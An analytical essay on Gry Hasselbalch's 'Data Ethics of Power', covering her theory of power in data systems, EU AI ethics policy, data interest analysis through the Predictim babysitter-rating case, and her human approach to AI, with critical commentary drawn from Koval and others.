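# Gry Hasselbalch's Data Ethics of Power: data, human-centric AI and data pollution

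## What Hasselbalch means by a data ethics of power

Gry Hasselbalch's *Data Ethics of Power* (2021) is about who gains and who loses power when governments and companies turn everyday life into data. Hasselbalch treats data ethics as a way to study the power in data systems and to help redistribute it, whereas other writers on the subject often set out principles, such as transparency or fairness, for the people who build those systems. She co-founded the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu and sat on several of the policy bodies she writes about.

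The book grew out of Hasselbalch's earlier work. In 2016 she and Pernille Tranberg published *Data Ethics: The New Competitive Advantage*, which described data ethics as "a social movement" that was also changing culture, technology and law. In 2018 she joined the Danish government's data ethics expert committee and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. Her 2019 article in *Internet Policy Review*, *Making sense of data ethics*, set out the theory and used it to analyse how European policymakers had come to talk about data ethics. In 2020, *Culture by design* extended the analysis to the EU's AI policy. She defended a doctoral thesis on the subject at the University of Copenhagen on 13 April 2021, according to a DataEthics.eu announcement also titled *Data Ethics of Power*. Edward Elgar published the book that December.

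The book opens with two chapters on big data, one about its infrastructures and one about social change and "data ethical governance". Two chapters on AI follow, about its infrastructures and about the interests and cultures that shape data systems. Hasselbalch takes up the question of what data ethics is only in the fifth chapter. In *New Algorithms of Power in the World of Algorithms*, a long Russian-language review, the philosopher Ekaterina Koval (2023) reads the book as having three parts: big data, AI, and the human being who lives among them.

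DataEthics.eu uses the 2019 article as its theoretical framing, and its *What is Data Ethics?* cites the article for the idea of data ethics as a cross-disciplinary study of how power is distributed in society's data systems. The think tank places its working definition within fundamental rights and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and aims to explain these power relations in terms that any business or engineer can understand. This aim is more modest than the theory's, because a company can follow the think tank's principles without considering a question the theory raises, which is whether the company should hold so much data in the first place.

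### The definition

In 2019, Hasselbalch defined a data ethics of power as "an action-oriented analytical framework" for making visible the power relations embedded in the "Big Data Society" and the conditions under which they are negotiated and distributed. Its purpose is to point to design, business, policy, social and cultural processes "that support a human ...". Hasselbalch uses "Big Data Society" to mean a society that converts things and people into data in order to organise itself and predict risks.

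Making power visible starts from the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 argument that technologies contain "arrangements of power and authority". A designer's choice can favour one group over another even if nobody intended it. Hasselbalch points to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described bias in computer systems for booking flights and for assigning medical graduates to their first jobs. Another of her case studies in the data ethics of power is ProPublica's 2016 "Machine Bias" investigation, which exposed discrimination in software for predicting future crime. In Koval's account, the book works on three levels: the design of a data system, the policies and legislative debates around it, and the wider movement of power and culture.

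The phrase about negotiation and distribution reflects Hasselbalch's view of power as something people bargain over from unequal positions, not something fixed inside a machine. Critics of surveillance used to worry mostly about the state. Hasselbalch is also concerned with companies that gain power by accumulating data and know far more about individuals than individuals know about them.

The last part of the definition is normative, since the framework is supposed to favour some arrangements of power over others as well as describe who holds it. Hasselbalch accepts this openly, and in her view no definition of data ethics in policymaking is neutral of values and politics. She is vague, however, about how to judge which arrangements are better. Her clearest illustration is a comparison of two smart cities in *Data, AI and Power*, a conference talk (Hasselbalch, 2021). One city treats sensor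 data as a commons, opens it to scientists and small firms, protects privacy by default and gives residents tools to manage their own data. In the other, a single company runs a central system that joins traffic video, public registers and facial recognition, and residents cannot find out why the police stopped their car. Most readers will agree about which city distributes power better. The comparison is much less helpful for judging a city somewhere between the two, where residents might gain a useful service by giving up some control.

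Hasselbalch's approach contrasts with that of the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who in 2016 defined data ethics as a branch of ethics that evaluates moral problems with data, algorithms and the practices around them, to find morally good solutions. They regarded the new name as mostly a semantic change within an older tradition of computer and information ethics. Hasselbalch draws on that tradition but thinks it stops too early. Her example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on masses of Facebook users. An applied ethicist can find the fault in the design: Facebook had built its interfaces to track users and share their data in bulk with third parties. Hasselbalch agrees, but adds that the design was inseparable from economic, political and cultural problems, in a system that spans many jurisdictions. This makes it hard to say where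 the moral problem begins and ends, or who could solve it. Her wider view also gives less direct guidance. An engineer can at least expect an answer about conduct from Floridi and Taddeo, but would mostly learn from Hasselbalch's framework whose interests to look for.

### Infrastructures of space and time

*Data Ethics of Power* examines big data sociotechnical infrastructures (BDSTIs) and artificial intelligence sociotechnical infrastructures (AISTIs). "Sociotechnical" means that the infrastructure includes laws, institutions, habits and interests as well as machines.

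Koval explains that BDSTIs reorganise space. Data crosses borders that still limit courts and regulators, so a dispute about one person's data can involve a company in one country, servers in another and the privacy law of a third. Governments have tried to restrict such transfers and raise the penalties for misuse, but the systems keep growing in size and complexity. AISTIs shape time. Developers train a system on data about the past, and people use its output to make present decisions that change the future. For example, developers train software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime on old records, which reflect where the police used to look and whom they used to arrest. If a judge then detains people based on its scores, the old pattern affects more people and may produce new records that seem to confirm it. Koval reports that Hasselbalch fears this kind of vicious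 circle, in which people come to believe that the predicted future is inevitable.

The division between space and time is useful but not very strict. Koval's own summary of the big data chapters includes machines that forecast behaviour from stored personal data, which seems to be about time as well. Hasselbalch also sees AI as a later stage in the evolution of big data systems, so we should expect some overlap.

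Hasselbalch takes from the historian Paul Edwards the point that infrastructures sit in the background, as "ordinary as trees, daylight, and dirt", until they fail. Her main example of this background becoming visible is the set of slides about PRISM, a US surveillance programme, that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. She reads the slides as a map of how a state's surveillance organisation, with its budgets and legal powers, connects to the technical design of the web and of social media platforms. People who used those platforms every day could now see that they were also part of a surveillance system.

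PRISM was working as its operators intended, but it lost its secrecy and, with it, the public's trust. HIIG's *How the infrastructure of the internet disappeared*, an essay from a Berlin institute for internet research, describes the revelations as a massive breach of trust and notes that mainstream journalists began to ask about encryption and the location of data centres. The example therefore supports Hasselbalch's claim about visibility if "failure" includes a loss of trust as well as a breakdown. However, as the HIIG essay also notes, infrastructure can become invisible again. A framework for making power visible is most needed when there are no leaks, but that is also when it has the least evidence to work with.

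### From policy vacuum to space of negotiation

When an infrastructure does become visible, people often find that they have no suitable rules for it. The philosopher James Moor described this situation in his 1985 essay "What is computer ethics?". Computers let people do new things that existing policies do not cover, which creates a "policy vacuum". Moor thought that a conceptual muddle usually comes with it, since people are unsure even how to describe the new situation. He also expected people's questions to change as a technology spreads. At first they ask how well it performs its function. Once it has spread through institutions and altered them, they start to ask about the nature and value of the activities themselves.

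Hasselbalch applies this to European data protection. The GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in 2012 and the EU adopted in 2016, did not fill every gap. Already in 2015, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that "adherence to the law is not enough", because the business models of big data put pressure on legal ideas such as consent and the duty to collect as little data as possible. In 2017, Sophie in 't Veld, a member of the European Parliament, spoke of a narrow grey area that legal provisions do not cover, where someone has to decide what matters more.

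To decide that, people have to state their values, and they tend to do so when their interests collide. An adviser to a member of the European Parliament told Hasselbalch that a conflict of interest "is when you start looking at the values". Interests collided often during the drafting of the GDPR. Privacy experts and national data protection commissioners had written the previous European law, the directive of 1995, without the involvement of business. American technology companies, consumer groups and civil liberties organisations all took part in the debate over the GDPR, which became known as one of the most lobbied laws in the EU's history. When negotiators considered an age limit of 16, some child advocates formed new alliances with US technology companies to defend teenagers' access to online services, and a last-minute change let member states lower the limit to 13.

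Hasselbalch calls a setting for this kind of contest a space of negotiation. Governments created many formal ones after the GDPR was adopted. Italy set up an AI task force in April 2017 and included a section on ethics in its first white paper. Britain announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Danish committee followed in March 2018, and the European Commission announced the AI HLEG in April. Hasselbalch asks readers to see these bodies as places where groups with different interests compete to define data ethics, rather than judge them only by the solutions they deliver.

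A space of negotiation can also be informal. Hasselbalch describes a working group in October 2018 that argued at length about whether to write its documents in Google Docs. Some members wanted an official position, because they thought Google did not comply sufficiently with European data protection law. Others thought the discussion was a waste of time, and one exclaimed, "These are just tools!" This small episode illustrates the concept well, because ethics was not on the agenda, yet the choice of an ordinary piece of software led members to disagree about what counts as an ethical question.

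Hasselbalch suggests that the fights over the GDPR helped bring about the ethics bodies that came afterwards. Her evidence is mainly that the bodies followed the fights and that policymakers used similar language in both. This makes the link plausible, but governments in those years were also writing AI strategies and worrying about competitiveness, and either could have produced ethics committees without the GDPR.

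### Data ethics as a form of power

When Hasselbalch presented her thesis, she said that data ethics is about power and also *is* power, which would explain why groups compete to define it. In DataEthics.eu's report on the thesis, she describes it as the power of governments, companies, "self-proclaimed experts" and academic disciplines to name the problems and their solutions, and so "to set the priorities" for technology in society.

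In Denmark, for example, the government gave its committee the economic task of writing recommendations for industry and turning responsible data sharing into a competitive advantage for the country. Four days after the announcement, the engineering newspaper *Ingeniøren*, concerned about public institutions that mishandled citizens' data, ran an editorial telling the responsible minister to start by complying with the law. Both sides could say they cared about data ethics, but the government saw the problem as companies needing advice, while the newspaper saw it as the state's own conduct. Because the government set the committee's task, it also decided which problem the committee would address.

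Speakers returned to this point at the book's launch in December 2021, as Stanusch reported for John Cabot University in *Unlimited love can serve as a weapon against the liquidity of power*. Nathalie Smuha, a former coordinator of the AI HLEG, said that actors with resources frame both the discussion and the laws, and that citizens often do not know what is at stake even when they have a space for debate. Hasselbalch gave the example of people who call the GDPR an obstacle to innovation. She argued that they assume one kind of innovation and that others are possible.

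Later events fit this description. In 2025 more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to a code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. DataEthics.eu's *An EU Digital Infrastructure Narrative* cites reports by two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that large American technology companies exerted considerable pressure on the process. It adds that the US government urged the Commission and several member states to oppose the draft. The process was formally open, but very few participants could call on a government to lobby for them.

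### The view from inside

The claim that data ethics is power also applies to Hasselbalch's own work, so it matters how she gathered her evidence. For the 2019 article she used what she calls an ethnographically informed approach, based on "active and embedded participation" in policy events, working groups and initiatives. She also drew on policy documents, speeches and press material from 2015 to 2018, and on the accounts of nine informants: two policy advisers, four officers of European institutions, a data protection commissioner, a national representative to the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and a European parliamentarian. All nine stayed anonymous to minimize the influence of their institutions' interests on them.

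Hasselbalch was herself one of the 12 members of the Danish committee and one of the 52 members of the AI HLEG. She had also founded an organisation active in the field and was vice chair of a group writing an engineering standard for AI agents that handle personal data. She states all of this in the article, and declared to the journal that no competing interests had influenced the text.

Hasselbalch's position as an insider has advantages. An outsider would probably never have heard the argument about Google Docs, and official minutes might well have left it out. The article also opens with criticism of her own side, a tweet that read "Where are the ethicists?", posted while she sat on a panel in Brussels.

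Hasselbalch concludes that ethics initiatives are valuable as open-ended spaces even when they settle nothing, but as a member of two of them she has an interest in that conclusion. Part of her evidence that data ethics has become a movement comes from her own 2016 book, and part of her evidence about policymakers comes from an event that DataEthics.eu hosted. The small number of informants is a weakness, but a bigger one is that none came from a technology company or a campaigning group, although the article is about negotiation among competing interests. Her fieldwork and the public record may have filled some of that gap. The article is a trustworthy account of how European officials and politicians understood data ethics, but a less reliable judgement of whether the ethics bodies did any good.

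### Ethics washing and the limits of negotiation

Many critics thought that ethics bodies did no good. Journalists called them toothless, and the scholar Ben Wagner warned in 2018 that ethics could become an escape from regulation. Critics accuse companies and governments of ethics washing, which means setting up an ethics board, publishing some principles, and pointing to them when anyone asks for binding rules. Hasselbalch takes the charge seriously, and in her thesis she described data ethics as a field in crisis, partly because it had become a cover for bad data practices.

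She replies that ethics initiatives complement the law and do not replace it. They can prepare new legislation, influence engineering standards, or change how organisations and schools deal with data. This is fairly convincing for data protection, since the GDPR was already law when most of the initiatives began and no committee could repeal it. It was less convincing for AI in 2018, when the EU had no AI law for ethics guidelines to complement and a company that hoped to delay regulation had good reason to praise them. The EU later adopted the AI Act, so the ethics work did not prevent a law. Whether it helped bring one about is a separate question, and the 2019 article does not trace any initiative to a legal result.

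Koval points to the same weakness by asking what happens if powerful players negotiate and then ignore the agreement. Ordinary people then only appear to share in power. Calling an ethics body a space of negotiation does not prevent this, because the body can still be used for ethics washing if breaking an agreement has no consequences.

Koval also makes two more specific objections to the book's account of governance. Hasselbalch describes data ethical governance as consciously testing an ethical idea at a particular moment. Koval notes that Hasselbalch's examples are mostly civic initiatives, such as the movement for personal data stores, which let individuals keep and control their own data. A small association can try out an idea like that quickly. Koval doubts that a state or a large technology company can do the same, and suspects that their slowness may sometimes serve sustainable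 development better than a revolutionary ethics would. Hasselbalch partly meets the objection when she says that the function of such governance is to create spaces for reflection and negotiation in a moment of crisis. Governments can certainly do that, and the committees of 2018 are examples. But this is a retreat from testing ideas in practice to talking about them, and critics of ethics washing complained about talk without action.

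The other objection is that the book, as Koval reads it, doesn't settle whether people gain power by writing the ethics of a technology or whether people who already have power decide what is ethical. Her own example is Sberbank, the large Russian bank. In 2023 its representatives called for ethical regulation of AI and presented it as a competitive advantage for the company. The Danish government had used almost the same argument five years earlier, and Hasselbalch and Tranberg had put it in the subtitle of their 2016 book.

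Hasselbalch could fairly say that influence runs both ways, as her claim that data ethics is power seems to imply. According to Koval, the book ends by recommending civil society and non-governmental organisations as "ethical governors", which would assess conflicts of value and need more knowledge and power to do so. DataEthics.eu is an organisation of that kind. The difficulty with this remedy is that someone would have to give these groups that power, most likely the governments and companies they are supposed to check.

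## Data interests and data cultures in the design of AI

When groups negotiate over a data system, much of the negotiation is about its design, because the design determines who gets the data and what they can do with it. In *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence*, Hasselbalch (2021) proposes examining this by asking which "data interests" an AI system serves and whether a different design would serve people better.

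Hasselbalch defines a data interest as an intention or motive that becomes a property of a technology, so that the technology arranges data in a way that supports it. For example, an advertiser's wish to know who has read a page becomes a piece of tracking code. Values are more general. *Culture by design* uses the philosopher Philip Brey's description of them as "idealized qualities or conditions in the world that people find good". A company can want its customers' location data without believing that the world is better when companies know where people are. A stakeholder is the person or group that has an interest, and a stakeholder's interests can conflict. A hospital may want to share patients' records with researchers and also to keep them confidential. Hasselbalch does not always distinguish these terms, and at one point treats the individual's interest in privacy as a value.

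The book sorts data interests by who holds them. Koval lists political, commercial and scientific interests, individuals' interests in their own personal data, and the interests of AI as a non-human agent. The last is odd, since software doesn't want anything. The 2021 article suggests, more sensibly, that the idea of AI as autonomous can be useful to someone. A company that blames "the algorithm" for a bad decision has an interest in people believing that the algorithm acted alone.

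### How design distributes power

One of Hasselbalch's two starting premises is Winner's, that a design can bring "wonderful breakthroughs by some social interests and crushing setbacks by others". In value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the 1990s, engineers address this by identifying the people a technology will affect, working out what those people value, and trying to resolve the conflicts in the design itself.

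The second premise, from science and technology studies, is that society keeps renegotiating the power in a technology after its designers have finished. Hasselbalch's example is a 2016 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues of word embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on how people use them. In a model built from news articles, "architect" and "philosopher" came out as extremely male words, and "nanny" and "receptionist" as extremely female ones. An employer who searches online for job candidates may then get a biased list. Hasselbalch traces the bias to the model, the journalism it was trained on, the developers' choices, employers who take the results as objective, and weak use of anti-discrimination law. A better model would fix only one of these causes, so the second premise limits what anyone can expect from the first.

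Hasselbalch uses the economic theory of principals and agents to explain what an AI system does among these parties. A principal, such as someone selling a house, delegates decisions to an agent, such as an estate agent. The arrangement is risky when one side knows much more than the other. In her view, people now delegate decisions to AI systems in a similar way, except that one system may manage information for several parties with conflicting interests. The data design, meaning who can see, use and correct the data, settles the trade-offs between those interests.

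The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a seller chooses an estate agent and can dismiss them, while many people assessed by an AI system did not choose it. Hasselbalch also contrasts unequal information with an ideal of "perfect information", in which everyone has the same amount and can decide rationally. (In game theory, the term strictly means that each player knows all the earlier moves.) But equal information would not create equal power, since a job applicant could see their own score and still be rejected because of it.

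### The AI HLEG guidelines and the five clusters

To establish what a fair balance of interests would be, Hasselbalch turns to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the AI HLEG published in April 2019. The group's members came from industry, civil society and academia and worked independently of the Commission. They revised their draft after feedback from more than 500 contributors, according to The Irish Times' *Do the right thing*.

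Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part is based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The guidelines turn these principles into seven requirements. People must be able to oversee the system and make informed decisions about it. The system must be safe and reliable, protect privacy and handle data properly, be open to inspection, treat people fairly whatever their background, and benefit society and the environment. Someone must also be accountable for it. The group added a list of questions for developers and issued the final version in 2020, after companies and institutions had tried it out. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* describes that version as a tool for self-evaluation.

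The guidelines were unusually influential for a document of this kind. Hasselbalch reports that about 700 expert groups were advising the Commission at the time and that it rarely devoted a communication to their work, but it endorsed the guidelines' seven requirements almost at once. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, also refers to the guidelines in a recital, although recitals are not binding by themselves.

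The guidelines do not discuss data interests directly, so Hasselbalch looked for them in the metaphors the text uses for data. She compared these with common metaphors in public debate and grouped them into five clusters, each with questions to ask about a design.

| Cluster | Main questions | Hasselbalch's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data as resource | Who provides the data, who wants it, and how does the human being benefit? | An employer wants minute details of the working day, and the employees want a limit. |
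| Data as power | Whom does access to the data strengthen or weaken? | The company behind COMPAS, the crime-prediction software that ProPublica investigated, kept its exact calculations secret. |
| Data as regulator | Does the design realise the values of the law, or barely comply? | A developer can take the GDPR into account and still fail to build in a principle such as collecting little data. |
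| Data as eyes | Who can see how the system handles data, and what data does it take in? | A dashboard gives social workers risk scores for people on benefits, who have no view of their own. |
| Data as risk | Whom could the design harm, and who wants to prevent it? | End-to-end encryption protects an individual's data but looks risky to an anti-terrorism officer. |

In the resource metaphor, data can be raw material for an industry or something that makes a person capable and secure. Hasselbalch sees a conflict whenever a company treats the second kind of resource as the first. The risk cluster draws on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who saw risks as anticipated futures. People with different interests anticipate different futures, so a list of risks reflects somebody's priorities.

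These clusters group questions, whereas the book's list groups the holders of interests, so a commercial interest could come up under all five clusters. The clusters also overlap, as Hasselbalch acknowledges for resource and power. The method depends heavily on her reading of the text, and she describes no check by a second reader, who might have found a different number of clusters.

Her closing example is P7006, a draft standard of the engineering association IEEE for personal AI agents, on which she was working as vice chair. Commercial assistants such as Alexa and Siri had raised concerns about whose interests they put first. The draft started from the individual's interest. Users would keep control of their data, have a "kill switch" to stop or reverse the agent's actions, and have a readable record of every decision. One principle included safeguards against revealing compromising information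 to law enforcement. The draft thus sided with the individual in the conflict between individuals and the security services that the encryption example had left open.

### Predictim

Hasselbalch's best example is Predictim, a Californian start-up that analysed babysitters' social media posts and sold parents automated ratings of their risk of drug abuse, bullying or a "bad attitude". Harwell reported in *Wanted*, a *Washington Post* story from November 2018, that one customer, the mother of a one-year-old, wanted more information than she could get from a criminal-background check, other parents' comments and an interview.

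Hasselbalch identifies each party's interest in the data. Predictim's developers wanted social media data to improve their product, and parents wanted the insights. Job seekers might have wanted to keep their posts private, or at least to read the report, which only the employer could see. Facebook and Twitter had their own interest in the data and blocked the app. Predictim's chief executive, Sal Parsa, replied that everyone looks people up on social media. Hasselbalch thinks he missed that society at large had become more worried about such uses of data.

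The platforms probably had mixed motives, because blocking Predictim's babysitter-rating app protected both babysitters and their own control of a valuable resource. NDTV's *Facebook, Twitter crack down on AI babysitter rating service* reported that Facebook had a rule against using personal data to decide whom to hire. This rule protected users, but Predictim complained that the platforms were mining the same data themselves, according to Packt Hub, and said it only wanted to help parents and "make a little money in the process".

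Hasselbalch does not apply her five clusters to Predictim, but they fit the case well. As a resource, the data came from babysitters, who had written most of it for friends, while parents and the company benefited from it. The data also gave parents power in a relationship where they already did the hiring. The regulator questions apply to Parsa's defence in CBS News' *AI babysitting service Predictim vows to stay online after being blocked*. He said that the company did not violate Facebook's policy because it used public data and no automated scrapers on the site. This defence addresses compliance but not the purpose of the rule.

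The "eyes" questions concern both the people and the software. Babysitters could not see their reports, and the software could easily misread a joke. Gizmodo Australia reported that when the journalist Brian Merchant tried the service, it rated his babysitter, who is Black, a moderate risk for disrespectfulness and gave a better score to a white friend who is quite vulgar online. Two people cannot establish a pattern, and the company said that its algorithms had no bias and that humans reviewed poor scores. On risk, Predictim's marketing described a child harmed by a babysitter. The risk that an innocent babysitter would lose work was just as much a product of the design, but customers did not bear it.

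Predictim had already tried a different design. At first the company emailed the babysitter for permission, and both the parent and the babysitter could read the report, Parsa told Gizmodo in *Predictim claims its AI can flag risky babysitters*. The company dropped this design because many parents, who were its paying customers, felt uncomfortable asking. Babysitters therefore lost their say over their data and their access to the report. This is strong evidence for Hasselbalch's claim that designs contain choices between interests.

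Restoring the earlier design would still have left problems. In *AI start-up that screens babysitters halts launch, citing heavy backlash*, the AI researcher Kate Crawford told Harwell that "low wage workers don't get to opt out". Someone who needs the job will probably give permission. Consent also would not make the scores more accurate. The clusters cover accuracy only indirectly, so an analyst who relied on them alone could recommend a fairer way to share a worthless prediction.

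By December 2018 Predictim had stopped making new scans and was offering refunds. The press, the platforms and the public had changed the balance of power within weeks, as one would expect from the second premise. But the babysitters had little part in this and depended on journalists taking an interest.

### Data cultures

Shared assumptions, as well as interests, shape the design of data systems. An engineer may keep all of a company's data, even if nobody has a plan for it, because everyone in the profession assumes that more data is better. Hasselbalch calls these assumptions a data culture. Koval explains that the book uses the term for the culturally shaped mental maps that engineers, designers, lawmakers and users bring to data systems. Some of a data culture is implicit, like the engineer's assumption, and some is written down in privacy laws and technical standards.

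Hasselbalch bases her concept of data cultures on two thinkers. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power systems, argued that engineers in different regions develop different "technological styles" as they adapt a technology to their surroundings, which explains why data systems might differ between places. He also thought that a system gains momentum from the organisations and people invested in it, and that competing cultures must then convert to the dominant one or perish. Raymond Williams, a founder of British cultural studies, described culture as "a whole way of life" that includes both the known meanings in which a society trains its members and the new ones that people offer and test. His account explains how people could change data systems. Hasselbalch adds that data cultures now spread across borders, which has weakened the link Hughes drew between style and territory.

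Koval gives an example from Russia. Users of Kandinsky 2.1, an image generator from Sber, asked for pictures of a "patriot" and got images with elements of the American flag, probably because of the training data. In the next version, any request for a patriot produced smiling children with flowers. The developers had apparently absorbed the data culture behind the first images without noticing, and they seem to have replaced those images deliberately.

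### Europe's AI agenda as a cultural position

In *Culture by design*, Hasselbalch applies these ideas to EU policy in 2018 and 2019. She finds that officials and experts used Europe's AI agenda to position Europe culturally, presenting "trustworthy AI" as a third way between the United States and China. At the AI HLEG's first meeting, in June 2018, a Commission representative said, "AI cannot be imposed on us".

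Hasselbalch divides the position into four components. The cultural context was a sense that AI was still young in European society and that Europeans could influence its momentum. The cultural foundation was a framework of values, based on fundamental rights and data protection, that puts human interests first. The technological data culture was the skills and working methods that AI developers should have, partly spelled out in the guidelines' assessment questions. The cultural data space was a plan for European data-sharing infrastructure, which the group wanted governments to treat as a public utility.

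Hasselbalch's main evidence for the third component is that the guidelines' title changed from "Trusted AI" to "Trustworthy AI". Hasselbalch and Søe (2019) explain in *Why trust in AI is not enough* that trust is an attitude, which a company can win through good public relations, while trustworthiness is a property that requires competence and a commitment to do what others rely on you to do. The new title therefore shifts attention from how the public feels to how developers act.

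The distinction is sound, but people disagree about whether it applies to AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member of the group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an essay excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy. Hasselbalch and Søe think that people might delegate trustworthiness to a system. Both sides could agree that the companies have to earn trust.

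The change is weaker evidence of a European culture. According to an endnote in *Culture by design*, the group adopted it at Hasselbalch's suggestion, after a conversation with Søe. Her colleagues discussed and accepted it, so it was more than a personal preference, but she is partly interpreting her own contribution. The values were not especially European either, since 42 countries adopted OECD principles for trustworthy AI within months. Hasselbalch reasonably replies that the European guidelines went further into how developers should build systems. Economics was also a motive, since it was the main focus of the Commission's first AI strategy. She accepts this, and complains that the Commission's 2020 strategy reduced the values mostly to legal compliance.

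### Barcelona and Hangzhou

The book contrasts two real cities to show how different data cultures produce different designs. In Koval's account, Barcelona treats data as a common good, and residents decide who gets their data and on what terms. Hangzhou, in China, uses City Brain to prevent traffic jams and accidents and to track illegal parking. Residents cannot influence or control the system, or choose whether to contribute data. Koval argues that this does not make City Brain unjust, because its designers chose a form of power that suits the Chinese state and society. If every design expresses a culture, Hasselbalch cannot criticise Hangzhou's merely for differing from Europe's. To answer Koval, she has to defend the interests of residents as a standard that applies in Hangzhou too.

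Barcelona's record is also less clear than the contrast implies. Its programme began after Ada Colau, a housing activist, became mayor in 2015. Bria (2019), in *Building digital cities from the ground up based around data sovereignty*, describes four years of work inside the city council with programmers and cryptographers to "devolve more power to citizens and residents". This is an account by someone who helped run the programme. Calzada and Almirall (2020), in *Data ecosystems for protecting European citizens’ digital rights*, use the city to illustrate limitations and contradictions as well as leadership. Calzati and van Loenen, in *A fourth way to the digital transformation* (2023), found that several barriers remained, above all a lack of the institutions and infrastructure the data commons needs to last. Barcelona's example shows that a city can choose another design, but it is still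 unclear whether that design can survive without the politicians who chose it.

### Whose interest comes first

Hasselbalch's method is good at revealing conflicts, but its only rule for resolving them is that the interest of the human being comes before commercial, state and even scientific interests. This works when an individual faces a company, but not in the Predictim case, where the parent worried about a child and the babysitter worried about privacy are both human beings. Hasselbalch's questions about how a design benefits "the human being" do not distinguish between people whose interests conflict.

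The rule also comes from guidelines that Hasselbalch helped to write, and she later questions this priority in the book. She says that how the guidelines were made would be a relevant subject for a data interest analysis, but the article studies only their text. This is a serious omission for a theory of power. Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, and readers of the article cannot learn which interests won. Hasselbalch does, however, offer the framework as a "compass" that complements the law and is not comprehensive.

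Calzati and van Loenen adopt Hasselbalch's term "data interests" and try to fill the gap in her account. They argue that the EU's focus on individual rights overlooks collective effects, since two parties who agree to share data can affect others who know nothing about it. In their "data republic", institutions would represent everyone's data interests and arbitrate conflicts case by case. This could handle a dispute between a parent and a babysitter, but it would give up the guarantee that the individual comes before the company or the state. The proposal is also still theoretical and has no tested rules for how an arbitrator should decide.

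## The human approach and its difference from human-centric AI

The core of what European policymakers call human-centric AI is the rule that the human being's interest comes first. The phrase entered policy debate in the late 2010s, but its users shared little more than an emphasis on the special status of humans, as Hasselbalch notes in *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence*. EU policymakers gave it a more definite meaning by tying it to fundamental rights. In the EU, it refers to systems that respect the individual's autonomy and dignity and that people can oversee.

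The term "human-centric" is now part of EU law. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes, and a recital adds that AI should be a tool for people that increases their well-being. The Act does not define "human-centric", so the term mainly helps courts and officials interpret the other articles. Article 14 comes closest to making human-centric AI a duty, because it requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, without changing the term. In *Inspiring women in AI*, an interview with the publisher Taylor & Francis, Hasselbalch says that the global AI race puts the human-centric approach under pressure, since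 the leading models have serious legal and ethical flaws.

### Responsibility for life in general

Critics object that the human-centric approach is anthropocentric and individualist because it focuses mainly on the human species and the single person. For example, an AI system that manages a farm's pigs could protect the farmer's privacy, explain its advice and obey every instruction while making the animals' lives worse. Under the AI HLEG's definition, developers should also consider nature and other living beings, but the definition describes these as part of the human ecosystem and gives humans a unique moral status.

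Hasselbalch replied to this objection when she presented her thesis in April 2021. According to DataEthics.eu, she argued that the approach is about people's ethical responsibility for "life and being in general", not about giving the individual priority. On this view, humans are special because they have duties, and other beings can still matter for their own sake. The farmer is the only one on the farm who can answer for what the system does to the pigs. This answers the charge of anthropocentrism well, but it doesn't settle how much income the farmer should give up for the pigs' welfare.

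The book calls this position the human approach and prefers it to the human-centric one. The dates do not support a change of mind between the July 2021 article, where the question is still whether a different design would benefit "the individual human being", and the book's publication that December. Hasselbalch had already given her reply in April, and the thesis had "A Human Approach" in its title. In the conference talk of November 2021, weeks before the book came out, she called for a "human-centric narrative". Hasselbalch (2023), in *Argonne National Laboratory’s AI Distinguished Lecture Series*, still recommended a reflective "human-centric" approach, and Edward Elgar advertises the book's "practical proposals for a human-centric approach".

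The change is therefore one of emphasis. Hasselbalch uses the policy term when she addresses policymakers and gives it a wider meaning when she writes theory. The two meanings can still lead to different decisions. A rule that puts the individual first would favour the farmer over the pigs, but a rule based on responsibility for life in general might not. Hasselbalch has not said which should take priority when they conflict.

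### The argument for human judgment

The human approach also has a practical aim, which is to keep people involved in important decisions. Koval's account of the book suggests an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems can act on norms that people have encoded in them.
2. Ethics also requires responsibility, doubt and intuition.
3. Only humans have these.
4. Critical decisions must therefore stay open to human judgment.

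Hasselbalch distinguishes moral agents, which can act on given norms and may include AI systems, from ethical agents, which can also bear responsibility for themselves, for society and for life as a whole. In her account, only humans can be ethical agents. She draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a car that sounds an alarm until the driver fastens the seat belt. The car's engineers have delegated a little of their own respect for the law to the machine.

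These terms can mislead because many philosophers reserve "moral agent" for a being that bears responsibility. Koval mentions a group of Russian researchers who hold that only humans are moral agents. Koval considers the disagreement mostly about wording, since both sides leave responsibility with humans.

### What the book takes from Bergson

The idea that ethics requires more than following norms comes from the French philosopher Henri Bergson (1859–1941). Hasselbalch opened her presentation of the thesis with the story of a famous philosopher of Jewish descent, recognisably Bergson, who went to a Paris police station to register his data under new antisemitic laws. The register was lawful, so the story illustrates how little a morality of rules can protect people.

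In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), Bergson distinguished static from dynamic morality. Static morality consists of the obligations that hold a group together. Hasselbalch explained to Leffler in *AI Must be Based on Human (s’) Rights* that it applies to one's own nation, organisation or profession. People can turn it into law or program it into a computer, but they can also set it aside in a war or a crisis. Dynamic morality comes from a love that extends beyond any group to all of humanity, animals, plants and the rest of nature, and it develops as people respond to new situations. Bergson called a society closed if it lives only by static morality and open if dynamic morality inspires it. Koval notes that the book uses "open society" to mean a good society.

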